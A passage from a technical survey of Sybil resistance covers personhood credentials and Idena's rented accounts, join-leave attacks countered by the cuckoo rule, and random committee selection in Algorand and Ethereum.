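| 18 million | 1.8% | 0.0018% |
| 1 billion | 63% | 0.1% |
| 8 billion | 99.97% | 0.8% |

The total number of people wrongly rejected grows even faster, roughly as *fN*²/2. If *f* is one in a trillion, a system wrongly rejects about 160 people while enrolling the first 18 million, and about 32 million by the time the whole world has applied.

Requiring a closer match reduces wrongful rejections but lets more repeat applicants through. If the system misses 1% of repeat applications, an attacker who applies a hundred more times can expect about one extra credential. This risk does not grow with *N*, because only the attacker's own earlier record can expose the attempt. Adding a second measurement, such as fingerprints, reduces wrongful rejections because the two false-match rates multiply if the errors are independent, but it requires collecting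 more data about people's bodies.

### Issuer power, exclusion and surveillance

The issuer decides who counts as a person. It can refuse applicants, revoke credentials, or secretly create 10,000 for itself. Services would struggle to detect this last abuse, a Sybil attack, because the unlinkability that protects Alice also hides the fake credentials. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits and a choice of several issuers, so that no single issuer controls access.

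Having several issuers weakens the limit, however. If a network accepts three, an attacker can hold three credentials while most honest people get only one. With *g* = 3 and a one-third bound, the exact version of Douceur's formula requires attackers to make up less than 1/7 of the people. A network of 700 people could then withstand at most 99 attackers, compared with 233 if everyone had one credential. Issuers could compare their records to find duplicates, but some people choose an issuer because they do not want another one to know about them. This conflict between finding duplicates and protecting privacy is smaller if nobody qualifies for more than one issuer, as when each serves the residents of a different state.

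Some people will have no credential. Adler and colleagues cite figures showing that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees often lose theirs. Biometric enrolment doesn't need documents, but it requires a device nearby. Coinlive reports that World plans to concentrate on a limited number of cities, in countries such as the United States, Germany and Japan, and to reduce its physical presence elsewhere. Adler and colleagues also note that a personhood credential might be easier to get than an official digital identity for online transactions, which 3.3 billion people lack. For people without a credential, they suggest fallback procedures and services that remain usable without one. Optional credentials are a reasonable answer for a social network, but a voting protocol that counts only credential holders would still exclude everyone else.

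Critics also fear surveillance. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, warns that whoever controls the Orbs could track people across borders, and that nobody can replace an iris pattern after a leak. World's co-founder Alex Blania told Blockworks that the company has no database of biometric data. But the system has to compare each newcomer with data derived from earlier scans, so some record of those scans must exist, even if it is not a photograph.

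Cryptography protects the use of a credential better than it protects enrolment. In Porcelli's system, a government that runs the issuer can see who has obtained tokens and how often, but not which sites they visit. It can also cut someone off by revoking their identity data, although tokens already issued remain valid until the period ends.

The strongest argument for accepting these risks is that the alternative may be worse. Adler and colleagues expect services overwhelmed by convincing AI accounts to demand full legal identification otherwise. That is plausible, but the argument justifies only credentials that protect privacy in practice, and most users cannot check the cryptography themselves.

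### Idena and the people behind its accounts

Idena is a useful test because its check on humanness and uniqueness largely worked. Every one to three weeks, all members had two minutes to solve six puzzles at the same time. Each puzzle showed a set of pictures in two orders, only one of which told a sensible story. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, found that bots did not manage to create accounts between August 2019 and May 2022. An unusually quick person might run two accounts, or very rarely three. (Nikulin founded Idena and Berman held its currency, so neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate its failure.)

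Each Idena account earned rewards and had one vote. Idena locked a fifth of the rewards, and withdrawing that share closed the account. This discouraged people from selling accounts, because a seller who still knew the private key could withdraw the locked rewards and leave the buyer with nothing.

Operators therefore paid recruits in local currency to solve the puzzles at each session, and kept the keys. Some distributed modified software that hid the keys from its users. One operator in Russia admitted to having more than 500 recruits, and one in Indonesia had over 1,400 paid accounts. An operator in Egypt posted a video of children taking part.

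An account's median reward was $14 per session, for perhaps 15 minutes of effort. Estimated median wages were $2.18 an hour in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, so an operator could use the network's rewards to pay people well by local standards for control of their accounts and still keep most of the money.

Idena responded in March 2021 by letting accounts join pools openly. A pool needed only one continuously running computer instead of one per account, but it had only one vote. The change made the concentration visible and probably increased it, because it cut the operators' costs. Between June 2021 and May 2022, accounts outside any pool fell from 62% of the network to 27%.

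Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. In all of them, accounts made transactions simultaneously or in sequence, and rewards flowed to the operator, which suggested that one party held each pool's keys. Some pools also sent money to each other, and treating each linked group as one entity left 23 entities. In May 2022, these controlled about 40% of the accounts and 48% of the rewards. The three largest had 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards.

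The transactions cannot show what the recruits understood. Some may have knowingly hired an operator to manage their keys, and a few seem to have returned by choice. Ohlhaver and colleagues consider such an arrangement unlikely for most recruits, since they found no advertisements for the service and no customer complaints. Two operators, who together had about 14% of the accounts, also said openly that they paid people to take part. A fault bound depends on who controls the accounts, and the evidence that operators controlled them is stronger than the evidence that they deceived anyone.

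The rule of one vote per pool limited the damage for a while. Accounts outside pools made up only 27% of the network but had 89% of the votes. But operators could withdraw their accounts from a pool, and each account would regain its vote after three sessions. For every 100 accounts, there were about 30 votes. If the 23 entities had withdrawn the 40 of every 100 accounts that they controlled, they would have held 57% of about 70 votes. None tried this, apparently because staying in pools was more profitable. In May 2022 the independent members used their majority to change the system, and Idena began to take locked-up money into account as well.

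### Bodies and independent decisions

A personhood credential shows that each member is a different person, but a fault bound concerns participants who decide independently. If 40 of 100 verified people hand their keys to one operator, the network has only 61 independent participants, counting the operator, and the operator's 40 identities exceed the one-third bound. Idena achieved what Ohlhaver and colleagues call *de jure* Sybil resistance, which keeps out bots, but not *de facto* Sybil resistance, which would also require detecting people who act on someone else's instructions.

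They go further and treat people who share the same sources of information as a milder form of the same problem. That is too broad for a protocol such as PBFT, because two members who read the same newspaper can each still refuse to sign conflicting histories. Shared influences matter more when members vote on questions of judgement.

In a fixed-membership protocol, a rented credential counts as a corrupted member, and the bound already allows for some of those. Credentials thus replace the problem of forged identities with bribery, which is still an improvement because every additional vote requires another person's cooperation. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite reports from 2023 of World IDs for sale on Chinese websites, with credentials from Cambodia and Kenya and an alleged price of $30 at one point. At that price, a third of the credentials in a million-member network would cost about $10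 million, compared with the $5,000 that friendly AI agents might need to infiltrate a trust graph of the same size.

Issuers can make buying a credential outright risky by letting the seller reclaim it. This does little against renting, because an operator who pays after each use loses almost nothing when someone quits. Porcelli argues that people who rent out their credentials at least use up their own allowance, since someone limited to one appearance per site cannot both rent it out and take part. But someone who never meant to use the site gives up nothing, and operators can look for such people.

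### Lending a credential to an AI agent

Many people will want AI agents to act for them online, but websites currently have few ways to admit them. Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published an email from an agent that had spent 20 hours trying to earn a few dollars. Its instructions forbade it to forge documents or to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. The agent reported that CAPTCHAs, blocks on data-centre addresses and limits on new accounts stopped it before any identity check could, and that declaring itself an AI made no difference. This single, unverified account does not show how well identity checks resist forgery, but it suggests that honest agents face the same barriers as disguised ones.

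A credential could let an agent prove that a person stands behind it. Adler and colleagues describe a marketplace that admits agents on this basis and suspends the credential if the person ignores harm their agent causes. World has released a tool for this purpose, AgentKit, which lets verified people delegate their World ID to AI agents, as signumgc explains in *Prevent Double Human*. Axios reports that the software companies Okta and Vercel are working with World on ways to verify that a person approved an agent's actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each human principal at most one root credential and tying every agent to its principal.

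If Alice runs 1,000 copies of an agent, a service that counts nullifiers still gives them one vote in total. However, the service cannot tell whether the agent works for Alice or for someone who pays her. In Porcelli's system, a token she lends to her own assistant looks exactly like one she rents to a stranger. Delegation also makes renting easier. Idena's operators had to get hundreds of people to their screens at the same minute, but someone who can delegate a credential to an agent could rent it out and not appear again until the issuer next asks for proof that its owner still holds it.

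## Join-leave attacks on small groups

Entry fees, trust graphs and personhood credentials can each limit an attacker to a small share of a network's identities, say 5%. That is low enough for a protocol in which every member votes on every decision, but large networks usually divide their members into small groups. An attacker with 5% of the identities may be able to gather enough of them in one group to control it.

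### Why large networks use groups

With 1,000 members, PBFT's two rounds of votes take about two million messages per request, because every member sends its votes to every other member. If the members instead form 100 groups of ten, each managing a hundredth of the data, a request takes about 180 messages and the groups can work in parallel.

Each group must satisfy the fault bound on its own. A captured group can delete its part of the data and send false messages to the others, so *Commensal Cuckoo* (Sen and Freedman, 2012) counts the whole system as failed once a single group fails.

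Some groups can exceed their fault limit even when the overall fraction of faulty members is low and there is no attack. Sen and Freedman mention a storage system with groups of four, each able to tolerate one faulty member. If 50 of 1,000 machines fail at random, three or four of the 250 groups will typically have at least two faulty members. Larger groups make this rare when failures are random, but they do not stop an attacker who can choose which groups its members join.

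### Taking over a group by rejoining

Suppose a network has 950 honest identities and 50 hostile ones in 100 groups, and assigns everyone who joins to a random group. An average group has 9.5 honest members, so ten hostile ones would outnumber them. The attacker picks a target group and makes its identities outside that group leave and rejoin until they land in it. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/100, so placing ten identities in the target takes about 1,000 attempts, or about 17 minutes at one attempt per second.

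The attacker never has more than 50 identities at once, so counting identities reveals nothing unusual. If the groups use a one-third bound, five hostile members are enough, and the attack takes about 500 attempts.

If the network assigns locations at random, attackers can't choose theirs in advance, as they could on IPFS, but they can leave and rejoin to try again. Scheideler (2005), in *How to Spread Adversarial Nodes?*, proved that random assignment alone fails in general. A larger group takes more hostile members to capture, but each attempt is also more likely to land in it. These effects cancel out, so the number of attempts needed to capture a group is roughly proportional to the size of the network, provided that the attacker has enough identities to outnumber one group.

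If the network reassigned all its members after every join, they would be copying data most of the time, so Scheideler asked how few members have to move. Two moves per join turn out to be enough, although card shuffling might suggest about log *n*, since shuffling a deck of *n* cards by swapping random pairs takes on the order of *n* log *n* swaps.

In Scheideler's model, members occupy positions on a ring, and each group is a stretch of neighbouring positions. The attack still works if each newcomer takes the position of a random member, who then moves to a new random position. Only the attacker's newcomers displace anyone, so a hostile member in the target group can lose its position only to another hostile member.

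Now suppose the displaced member takes the position of a second random member, and this second member moves to the new position. An honest member can then displace a hostile one. With this rule, honest members very probably keep their majority in every group if there is less than one hostile member for every three honest ones. With one hostile member for every four honest ones, the hostile share of any group stays below about 47%.

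### The cuckoo rule

Awerbuch and Scheideler (2006), in *Towards a scalable and robust DHT*, introduced a similar method called the cuckoo rule. It places members at points on a line from 0 to 1 and divides the line into small regions, each with room for about *k* honest members, where *k* is a constant such as 4. A group consists of many neighbouring regions. When someone joins:

1. The network draws a random point and places the newcomer there.
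2. Everyone who was already in the region around that point has to leave it.
3. Each evicted member moves to a new random point, without displacing anyone else.

Under random placement alone, hostile members that reach the target never have to leave. Under the cuckoo rule, each one that joins a region evicts any that joined it earlier, so a region never contains more than one member that arrived by joining. The rest arrived through evictions, which the attacker cannot steer.

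The lecture notes *Decentralized overlay networks I* sketch a proof based on this observation. Let *n* be the number of honest members, and let ε be the number of hostile members for each honest one. A join hits a given region with probability *k*/*n*, so about *n*/*k* joins pass between hits. Each of them evicts about *k* honest members somewhere in the network, which makes *n* evictions. A fraction *k*/*n* of those members, or *k* of them, land in the given region. At most about ε*k* hostile members arrive in the same way, plus the one that joined there directly. Honest members therefore keep their majority if

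1 + ε*k* < *k*, or equivalently ε < 1 − 1/*k*.

In the example, ε is 50/950, or about 0.053. With *k* = 4, the target has about 4 honest members per region and at most 1.2 hostile ones, so the attacker can raise its share there from 5% to about 23%. The honest majority would hold until ε reached 0.75, when 43% of all identities would be hostile. Keeping every group below one-third hostile requires ε < ½ − 1/*k*, which for *k* = 4 limits hostile identities to 20% of the total.

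These figures are averages, so a group must contain enough regions for random variation to even out. Awerbuch and Scheideler proved that if group size is proportional to log *n*, all groups keep their honest majority with high probability, even if the attacker rejoins *n*² or *n*³ times. The proof does not show that the constant of proportionality is small.

The rule also needs random numbers that the attacker cannot influence. If the members of a group each commit to a secret number, then reveal and combine them, a hostile member who reveals last can see where the newcomer would land and refuse to continue, which forces another draw. In *Robust Random Number Generation for Peer-to-Peer Systems*, Awerbuch and Scheideler have each of a group's *m* members supervise one draw in turn, and every successful draw triggers evictions. If *t* members are hostile, they can spoil at most 2*t* of the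 *m* draws. This method works only if less than a sixth of the group is hostile, a much stricter condition than an honest majority. In the example, *k* would have to be at least 7 to keep the attacker's share that low.

### Forcing honest members out

The cuckoo rule assumes that the attacker can make only its own members leave. But an attacker can also flood honest machines with traffic until they drop out, emptying the target of honest members. *Towards Scalable and Robust Overlay Networks* (Awerbuch and Scheideler, 2007) added a rule for departures. When a member leaves, the network picks a random region near the vacated point and swaps it with a random region from anywhere on the line. The members of the region it picked and the member who left have to join again under the cuckoo rule. Driving honest members out of the target therefore brings in members from elsewhere.

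According to the lecture notes, the condition is then

ε < ¼ − (2 log *k* + 1)/*k*.

The right-hand side is positive only if *k* is in the dozens, so each join must move dozens of members. *Scalable and Secure Aggregation in Distributed Networks* (Gambs, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2011) uses such groups to count votes in a poll and gives the limits as shares of all members. Attackers must make up less than half of the members if they cannot force honest members out, and less than a fifth if they can.

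Ordinary turnover can also help an attacker whose members never leave. Anceaume, Ludinard and colleagues (2009) studied this strategy in *Analytical Study of Adversarial Strategies in Cluster-based Overlays*. Suppose a group of ten starts with no hostile members, and a newcomer replaces each member who leaves. If 5% of newcomers are hostile, the group will have four hostile members after about 80 honest departures. This model assumes that the 5% stays constant however many hostile members have already joined, but it would fall if the attacker's total were capped.

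Their remedy is to make identities expire. An authority certifies each member's key and starting date, and the member's location is a hash whose inputs include the number of periods since that date. When a period ends, neighbours disconnect any member who has not moved to the new location. The fraction of captured groups then settles at a limited level, regardless of where it started. That may be acceptable when groups store copies of the same files, but not in Sen and Freedman's setting, where capturing one group counts as a failure of the whole system. Expiry also keeps members moving when nobody is attacking, whereas the cuckoo rule moves them only when someone joins.

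### What happens at practical sizes

Sen and Freedman simulated the cuckoo rule to find out how large the groups have to be. In each round, their attacker found the group with the smallest hostile fraction and made one of its hostile members rejoin, which kept as many other groups as possible close to failure. A network passed if it completed three consecutive trials of 100,000 rounds without any group reaching the limit.

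In networks of 2,048 or more members, groups needed at least 256 members to withstand an attacker with just 1% of the identities. With groups of 64, a network of 8,192 members could tolerate only 0.2%, or about 16 hostile identities. All 16 together would have made up less than a third of an average group, but the networks still failed because the groups became very unequal in size.

Most of the failures were due to bad luck. With *k* = 4, a newcomer should evict about four members, but the actual number ranged from 0 to 18. A group should also receive about four evicted members between newcomers, but it often received none, so two hostile newcomers could arrive in quick succession.

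Sen and Freedman's commensal cuckoo rule makes both steps much less random. A group that accepts a newcomer evicts *k* randomly chosen members, or more if the group is larger than average and fewer if it is smaller. It then refuses further newcomers until it has received at least *k* − 1 evicted members from other groups. A refused newcomer tries another random location.

The table gives the largest hostile share that networks with groups of 64 survived:

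| Members | Limit per group | Cuckoo rule | Commensal cuckoo rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | one third | 2.84% | 7.39% |
| 2,048 | one third | 0.80% | 6.95% |
| 8,192 | one third | 0.20% | 6.51% |
| 512 | one half | 5.34% | 18.54% |
| 2,048 | one half | 1.44% | 18.03% |
| 8,192 | one half | 0.40% | 16.60% |

In the largest network, the new rule tolerates about 530 hostile identities instead of 16 under the one-third limit. Groups can use the one-half limit if they put consistency before liveness. When a group stops responding, other groups can supply backups or replacements.

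Evicting more members can make groups last much longer. In a network of 8,192 members with one hostile member for every 20 honest ones, a group failed after 3,158 rounds with *k* = 4, but none failed in 100,000 rounds with *k* = 6.

Refusing newcomers allows a different attack. Evicted hostile members can leave the network instead of moving to their new groups, so that no group ever receives enough members to accept a newcomer. Sen and Freedman propose that a group count every member it has been told to expect, whether or not that member arrives.

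The commensal rule is supported by simulations but, unlike the original rule, has no proof. A run of 100,000 rounds would last 28 hours at one rejoin per second, which is short for a network meant to run for years.

### Networks that grow

The cuckoo rule assumes that the network's size varies by at most a constant factor. If a network with 50 groups grows from 1,000 members to a million, its groups grow from 20 members to 20,000, and voting within them becomes impractical. *Highly Dynamic Distributed Computing with Byzantine Failures* (Guerraoui, Huc and Kermarrec, 2012) presents NOW (Neighbors On Watch), a protocol whose groups, called clusters, split when they become too large and merge when too small. The protocol allows a network with a maximum of a million members to have as few as 1,000.

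A newcomer contacts any cluster, whose members start a random walk from cluster to cluster, jointly drawing the random numbers that decide each step. The walk ends at a random cluster, chosen with probability proportional to its size. The newcomer joins that cluster, which then exchanges all its members for random members of other clusters. If an attacker has gathered nine hostile members in a target cluster and a tenth lands there, the exchange scatters all ten. Departures also trigger exchanges, so driving honest members out does not help the attacker either.

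A cluster accepts a message from a neighbouring cluster only if more than half of the neighbour's members send it. Clusters can therefore treat each other as single honest participants, as long as the attacker controls none of them.

Guerraoui and colleagues prove that every cluster very probably stays more than two-thirds honest if attackers control at most ⅓ − ε of all members, where ε is now a fixed safety margin. The margin is necessary because if exactly a third of all members were hostile, many clusters would have more than a third by chance. A smaller margin requires larger clusters. They assume that the attacker can corrupt members only as they join.

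Each exchange takes on the order of log⁶ *N* messages and log⁴ *N* rounds of communication, where *N* is the largest size the network can reach. This is far fewer messages than contacting every member would take, but only in very large networks. With base-2 logarithms and no constant factors, log⁶ *N* is about 64 million when *N* is one million, and it falls below *N* only at around half a billion members. NOW shows that such a network is possible, but it is far from a practical design.

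*OverChain* (Aradhya, Gilbert and Hobor, 2022) makes joining faster by using a blockchain for coordination. A newcomer reads a public copy of the chain and solves a puzzle whose solution assigns it to a random committee. Each block also names one network member, and the members named in roughly the last √*N* blocks serve as a directory. Each tracks who belongs to certain committees, so the newcomer can ask a few of them whom to contact. Joining takes a constant number of rounds, and committees need not run random walks or agree on random numbers.

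OverChain can also recover if an attacker suddenly captures a limited fraction of the committees, because the rest can keep adding blocks and replacing members. NOW and the cuckoo rule have no such guarantee, since both rely on every group being sound. However, OverChain limits turnover. The time in which half of the honest members may leave must be on the order of √*N* log *N* blocks. For 10,000 members and a block every ten minutes, that is about nine days, ignoring constants.

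### Reshuffling in sharded blockchains

A sharded blockchain splits its ledger among groups of validators, called shards or committees, which process different transactions in parallel. A captured shard could approve payments with money that does not exist, and the recipients could then spend it in other shards.

Elastico, which Luu and colleagues proposed in 2016, rebuilds all its committees in every epoch. Each participant solves a new puzzle, and the last bits of the solution determine the committee. An attacker who wants a different committee must solve another puzzle, so repeated attempts use up computing power. But honest participants must also solve a puzzle in every epoch, and committees cannot start work until they have enough members.

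Each rebuild also creates a new risk that chance will put too many attackers in one committee. Elastico was designed to tolerate attackers with up to a quarter of the computing power, and it used committees of about 100 members. At that limit, a given committee has about a 3% chance of being more than a third hostile, so with 16 committees, about one rebuild in three would produce at least one unsafe committee. Frequent reshuffling prevents an attacker from accumulating members in one group, but it makes large groups more important.

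OmniLedger, by Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, uses larger shards and reassigns validators about once a day. New validators must download a shard's data before they can check its transactions. OmniLedger therefore replaces fewer than a third of a shard's validators at a time, so the remaining ones can keep the shard running.

These downloads can be the main overhead of reshuffling. Suppose 1,600 validators serve 16 shards, each with 10 gigabytes of data. A complete random reassignment moves about 1,500 validators, who together download 15 terabytes. If 20 validators join in a day and each displaces four others, those 100 validators download only one terabyte in total.

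RapidChain, by Zamani, Movahedi and Raykova, uses a version of the cuckoo rule to take this lower-overhead approach. At the end of each roughly daily epoch, it places newcomers in the larger half of the committees and moves a few existing members to the smaller half, which keeps the sizes similar. RapidChain assumes that messages within a committee arrive on time, so its committees can use the one-half bound. This lets it tolerate attackers who control up to a third of all members.

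### The cap on total identities

All these methods spread hostile members across the groups, which helps only if there are few enough of them. If the attacker in the opening example had 1,000 identities instead of 50, an average group would have 9.5 honest members and 10 hostile ones. Even if no identity ever rejoined, perfect shuffling would then give the attacker a majority in about half of the groups.

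Aradhya and colleagues point out that the earlier schemes, including the cuckoo rule and NOW, assume some other mechanism limits the number of hostile identities. Gambs and colleagues rely on a trusted authority to issue keys, while OverChain, Elastico and RapidChain use puzzles.

An entry fee also makes the attack more expensive if the network charges it for every join. The attacker in the example would pay 50 times to enter and 1,000 times to rejoin, and a fee that rises with the joining rate would add to the cost. Personhood credentials allow a different defence. Each member keeps the same pseudonym, so the network can return rejoining members to their old groups, and an attacker can no longer get a new group by leaving. This works only if credentials are hard to replace, because an attacker with a new pseudonym would be assigned a group again.

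## Random committees and attackers who choose their targets late

Join-leave attacks work because groups last long enough for an attacker to concentrate its identities in one. A network can avoid lasting groups through sortition, which means drawing a small committee at random for each decision and dissolving it afterwards. The draw can still select too many attacker-controlled members by chance, and an attacker who learns the result in time can target the chosen members.

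### Why a small sample can stand in for everyone

Suppose each of a committee's *n* seats goes to a hostile participant with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of at least *k* hostile seats is then the binomial sum

P = Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i), with i running from k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* seats are hostile. Under the one-third bound, a committee of 100 fails with 34 hostile members and a committee of 1,000 with 334. If a quarter of the population's voting weight is hostile, the sum is 2.76% for the smaller committee and 1.70 × 10⁻⁹ for the larger one. A network that drew a new committee every minute would get a bad committee of 100 about every 36 minutes, and a bad committee of 1,000 about once in 1,100 years.

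The larger committee is safer because random variation grows only with the square root of its size. A committee of 100 has 25 hostile members on average with a standard deviation of 4.3, so 34 is about two standard deviations above average. A committee of 1,000 has 250 on average with a standard deviation of 13.7, so 334 is about six standard deviations above average. The formula does not include the size of the population, so a committee of 1,000 is as safe in a network of ten million people as in one of a hundred thousand.

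The hostile share of the population matters a great deal:

| Hostile share of the population | At least 34 hostile seats out of 100 | At least 334 hostile seats out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.07% | 2 × 10⁻²³ |
| 25% | 2.76% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 30% | 22% | 1.1% |
| 33⅓% | 48% | 49% |

If the faulty share of a population is just under one third, a randomly chosen committee will exceed the one-third bound about half the time. Adding seats does not help, because the faulty share of a larger committee only tends to be closer to the population's. The population's faulty share must therefore be clearly below the bound its committees have to meet, and the smaller the margin, the larger the committees must be.

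### Drawing seats with a verifiable random function

Participants can run the draw without an organiser if each can prove its own result, which a verifiable random function (VRF) lets them do. A VRF takes a private key and an input, and returns a hash and a proof. The key and the input determine the hash, so the owner cannot try again for a better one. The hash looks random to anyone without the private key, but anyone with the matching public key can use the proof to check it.

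*Algorand*, by Gilad, Hemo and colleagues, describes how the cryptocurrency of the same name uses a verifiable random function (VRF) to draw committees weighted by account balance. Suppose there are a million coins and the committee should average 2,000 seats, so each coin has a 0.2% chance of winning a seat. Alice, who has 500 coins, then wins one seat on average.

1. The network publishes a random seed.
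2. Alice's computer applies the VRF to the seed and a label for the role, such as "committee member, round 50, step 3". It scales the hash to a number between 0 and 1.
3. By the binomial formula, 500 coins win no seat with probability 36.8%, one seat with probability 36.8% and two with probability 18.4%. Alice therefore gets no seat if her number is below 0.368, one if it is between 0.368 and 0.736, two if it is between 0.736 and 0.920, and so on. If her number is 0.8, she has two seats.
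4. Alice sends out her vote with the hash and the proof. The other participants look up her balance in the ledger, check the proof, repeat the comparison and count her vote twice.

If Alice splits her coins among 500 keys, each key has a 0.2% chance of winning a seat, and together they still win one seat on average. The probability of each outcome also stays the same, including the 36.8% chance of no seat, because each coin effectively has its own draw whichever key holds it. The protocol must let one key win several seats, because otherwise an owner of 50,000 coins would get one seat with a single key but about 100 by spreading the coins over many keys.

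An attacker who already knew the seed could generate new keys until one of them won an unusual number of seats. Algorand therefore uses only keys and balances that were on the ledger well before the seed became known. Algorand's *Security Model* refers to the stake that was online 322 rounds earlier. Using older records protects better against an attacker who can predict seeds, but it also gives votes to more people who have since sold their coins and have nothing left to lose.

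### Committee sizes in Algorand and Ethereum

Algorand assumes that honest owners hold at least 80% of the money, although its voting protocol needs only two-thirds. In the version that Gilad and colleagues tested, an ordinary voting step has 2,000 seats on average, and a decision needs more than 1,370 votes (68.5% of that average). A final step, which makes a block irreversible, has 10,000 seats and needs more than 7,400 votes.

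As in PBFT, the honest members must be able to reach the threshold alone, and two conflicting blocks must not both be able to reach it. An average committee has 1,600 honest and 400 hostile seats, so the honest members can supply 1,600 votes. Two conflicting blocks can get at most 800 + 400 = 1,200 votes each, with the honest votes split evenly and the hostile members voting for both. The threshold lies between 1,200 and 1,600, about six standard deviations from both. Gilad and colleagues put the chance that a committee violates either condition at 5 × 10⁻⁹.

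By the same calculation, the required size depends on the honest share *h*. With τ seats on average, the honest members have *h*τ votes, and two conflicting blocks can each get (1 − *h*/2)τ. The gap between these is (3*h*/2 − 1)τ, which is zero when *h* is two-thirds. The gap falls from a fifth of the committee at *h* = 80% to a twentieth at 70%. Because random variation grows with the square root of τ, a gap four times narrower requires a committee 16 times as large, or about 32,000 seats.

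The final committee is larger because it has to prevent conflicts even when the attacker controls all message delivery for a day or more. Gilad and colleagues prove that a conflict with a final block should occur at most about once in 10 billion rounds, or about 19,000 years at a minute per round.

These sizes stay fixed as the network grows. In a test with 50,000 simulated users on 1,000 rented machines, Algorand confirmed a block in about 22 seconds. In a more constrained setup with up to 500,000 users, rounds took about four times as long, but their length hardly increased with the number of users.

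Ethereum's committees have a target minimum of only 128 validators. eth2book's *Part 2* traces this number to a calculation by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. He looked for the smallest committee in which an attacker with a third of all validators would have less than a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance (about one in a trillion) of getting two-thirds of the seats. His answer was 111 members, although the binomial formula gives 109. The target of 128 is the next power of two, and at that size the attacker's chance is 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵.

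A committee this small is enough because the condition is much weaker than Algorand's. It prevents the attacker from making decisions alone, but about half the time the same attacker would have more than a third of the seats, which is enough to block decisions.

In Ethereum's current protocol the minimum hardly matters, because no committee acts alone. Every active validator belongs to one committee in each 6.4-minute epoch, and a block becomes final only with votes from two-thirds of the whole validator set. Ethereum's committees spread the work of voting over time, whereas Algorand's decide for everyone else. Finality in Ethereum therefore involves no sampling error, but it requires many more validators to vote.

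### Corrupting members after the draw

The binomial formula assumes that the attacker chose its participants before the draw, but an adaptive adversary can wait for the result. In a population of a million, it can capture an announced committee of 1,000 by bribing or hacking 334 people, or 0.03% of the population. *Communication Complexity of Byzantine Agreement, Revisited* (Abraham, Chan and colleagues, 2018) notes that a publicly drawn committee works well against a static adversary, but an adaptive one can take over all of it.

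Ethereum has one announced, long-serving committee, the sync committee. Its 512 validators sign block headers for about 27 hours so that light clients, which do not process the whole chain, can follow it. Signatures from two-thirds of them, or 342, are enough. Snowfork, which analysed the committee for its Snowbridge project, accepts that light clients get somewhat weaker security than the main protocol.

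In Algorand, only Alice can compute her VRF result, so an attacker does not know that she has a seat until she votes. By then she has finished, because each member sends only one message and the next step has a new committee. To influence that step, the attacker again has to guess whom to corrupt, and it can do no better than picking coins at random.

This works only if the new members can continue where the old ones stopped. Members of Algorand's committees keep no secrets except their private keys, and all users see and count the votes, so anyone can take over at the next step. Chen and Micali called this player replaceability in an earlier report, also titled *Algorand* (2016). *Formal Modeling and Verification of the Algorand Consensus Protocol in CADP* (2025) describes the benefit as security that does not depend on particular participants staying online or honest.

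Even if each committee member speaks only once, an attacker can still corrupt members after they vote. Suppose 1,371 votes have just approved a block. The attacker now knows who cast them, and the voters' proofs of selection remain valid for that step. If it corrupts these voters immediately, it can use their keys to sign 1,371 votes for a different block. The attacker doesn't need to predict the committee, and the voters it corrupts may own only a tiny fraction of the money.

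Chen and Micali closed this gap with short-lived signing keys. A member signs its vote and erases the key before sending the vote, so an attacker who takes over the member later has no key to sign with. Gilad and colleagues did not implement this in their prototype, but Algorand's current specification requires a new key for every round. Key erasure also protects proof-of-stake ledgers from long-range attacks, and in both cases nobody can check that the keys were erased.

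Abraham and colleagues found a way to do without erasure when the committee votes on a yes-or-no question. They include the answer in the VRF's input, so each answer has its own draw. A member selected to vote "yes" is no more likely than anyone else to be selected to vote "no", so corrupting that member after the vote helps the attacker no more than corrupting anyone else.

The drawback is that hostile participants can enter both draws. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 participants are hostile, and each draw gives a participant a one-in-ten chance of a seat. The hostile participants make 4,000 entries and the honest ones make 8,000, which produces about 1,200 votes on average. If each decision needs 667 votes, two conflicting decisions need 1,334, about four standard deviations above that average. Larger committees would make conflicting decisions even less likely.

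### Attackers who can withdraw messages

All these defences assume that an attacker cannot delete a vote after it has been sent. An attacker who controls the routers that connect participants to the internet could see Alice's vote leave her computer, take over her computer, and delete the vote before anyone receives it. Abraham and colleagues call this after-the-fact removal, and they prove that no protocol can withstand it without a large amount of communication.

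Their result concerns broadcast, in which everyone must settle on a leader's value. If a protocol succeeds with probability at least ¾ + ε against such an attacker, honest participants must send at least (ε*f*)² messages on average, where *f* is the number of participants the attacker can corrupt. Doubling both the population and *f* quadruples this minimum but only doubles the number of messages a fixed-size committee sends to everyone else, so a large enough network cannot rely on small committees against this attacker.

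The proof isolates one randomly chosen participant, Carol. If the protocol uses few messages, Carol probably receives at most *f*/2 of them. Whenever someone tries to send her one, the attacker corrupts the sender and deletes the message. Carol receives nothing, so she has to guess the value or never decide. The other honest participants see exactly what they would see if Carol were faulty and ignoring her messages, so they have to decide without her. The bound holds even for protocols that use proof of work, and even if the only fault of corrupted participants is losing messages.

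If attackers cannot withdraw messages, small committees can tolerate almost as many faults as the standard bounds allow. Abraham and colleagues give protocols that tolerate any fixed hostile fraction below a half in a synchronous network, and below a third under partial synchrony.

Something close to the stronger attack is possible in real networks. Algorand's blocks are too large for a single network packet, so a fast attacker could spot someone starting to send a block and flood that person's connection before the rest is sent. Gilad and colleagues therefore guarantee progress only if targeting a user takes an attacker longer than the few seconds needed to send a block. They argue that a faster attacker could probably disrupt the whole network.

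### Steering the seed

In an attack called grinding, an attacker who can choose between several seeds calculates the result of each and keeps the best one. In Algorand, whoever proposes a block also computes the next seed, by applying the VRF to the previous seed and the round number. The VRF allows only one result, but a proposer can withhold the block, and the protocol then uses a hash of the previous seed. If the *c* highest-ranked proposers in a round are all hostile, they can choose between *c* + 1 seeds. Gilad and colleagues prove that this influence is unlikely to last. With an honest share of at least two-thirds, the chance that an attacker controls *k* blocks in a row is at most 0.84^*k*, which is less than 10⁻¹⁸ for 238 blocks.

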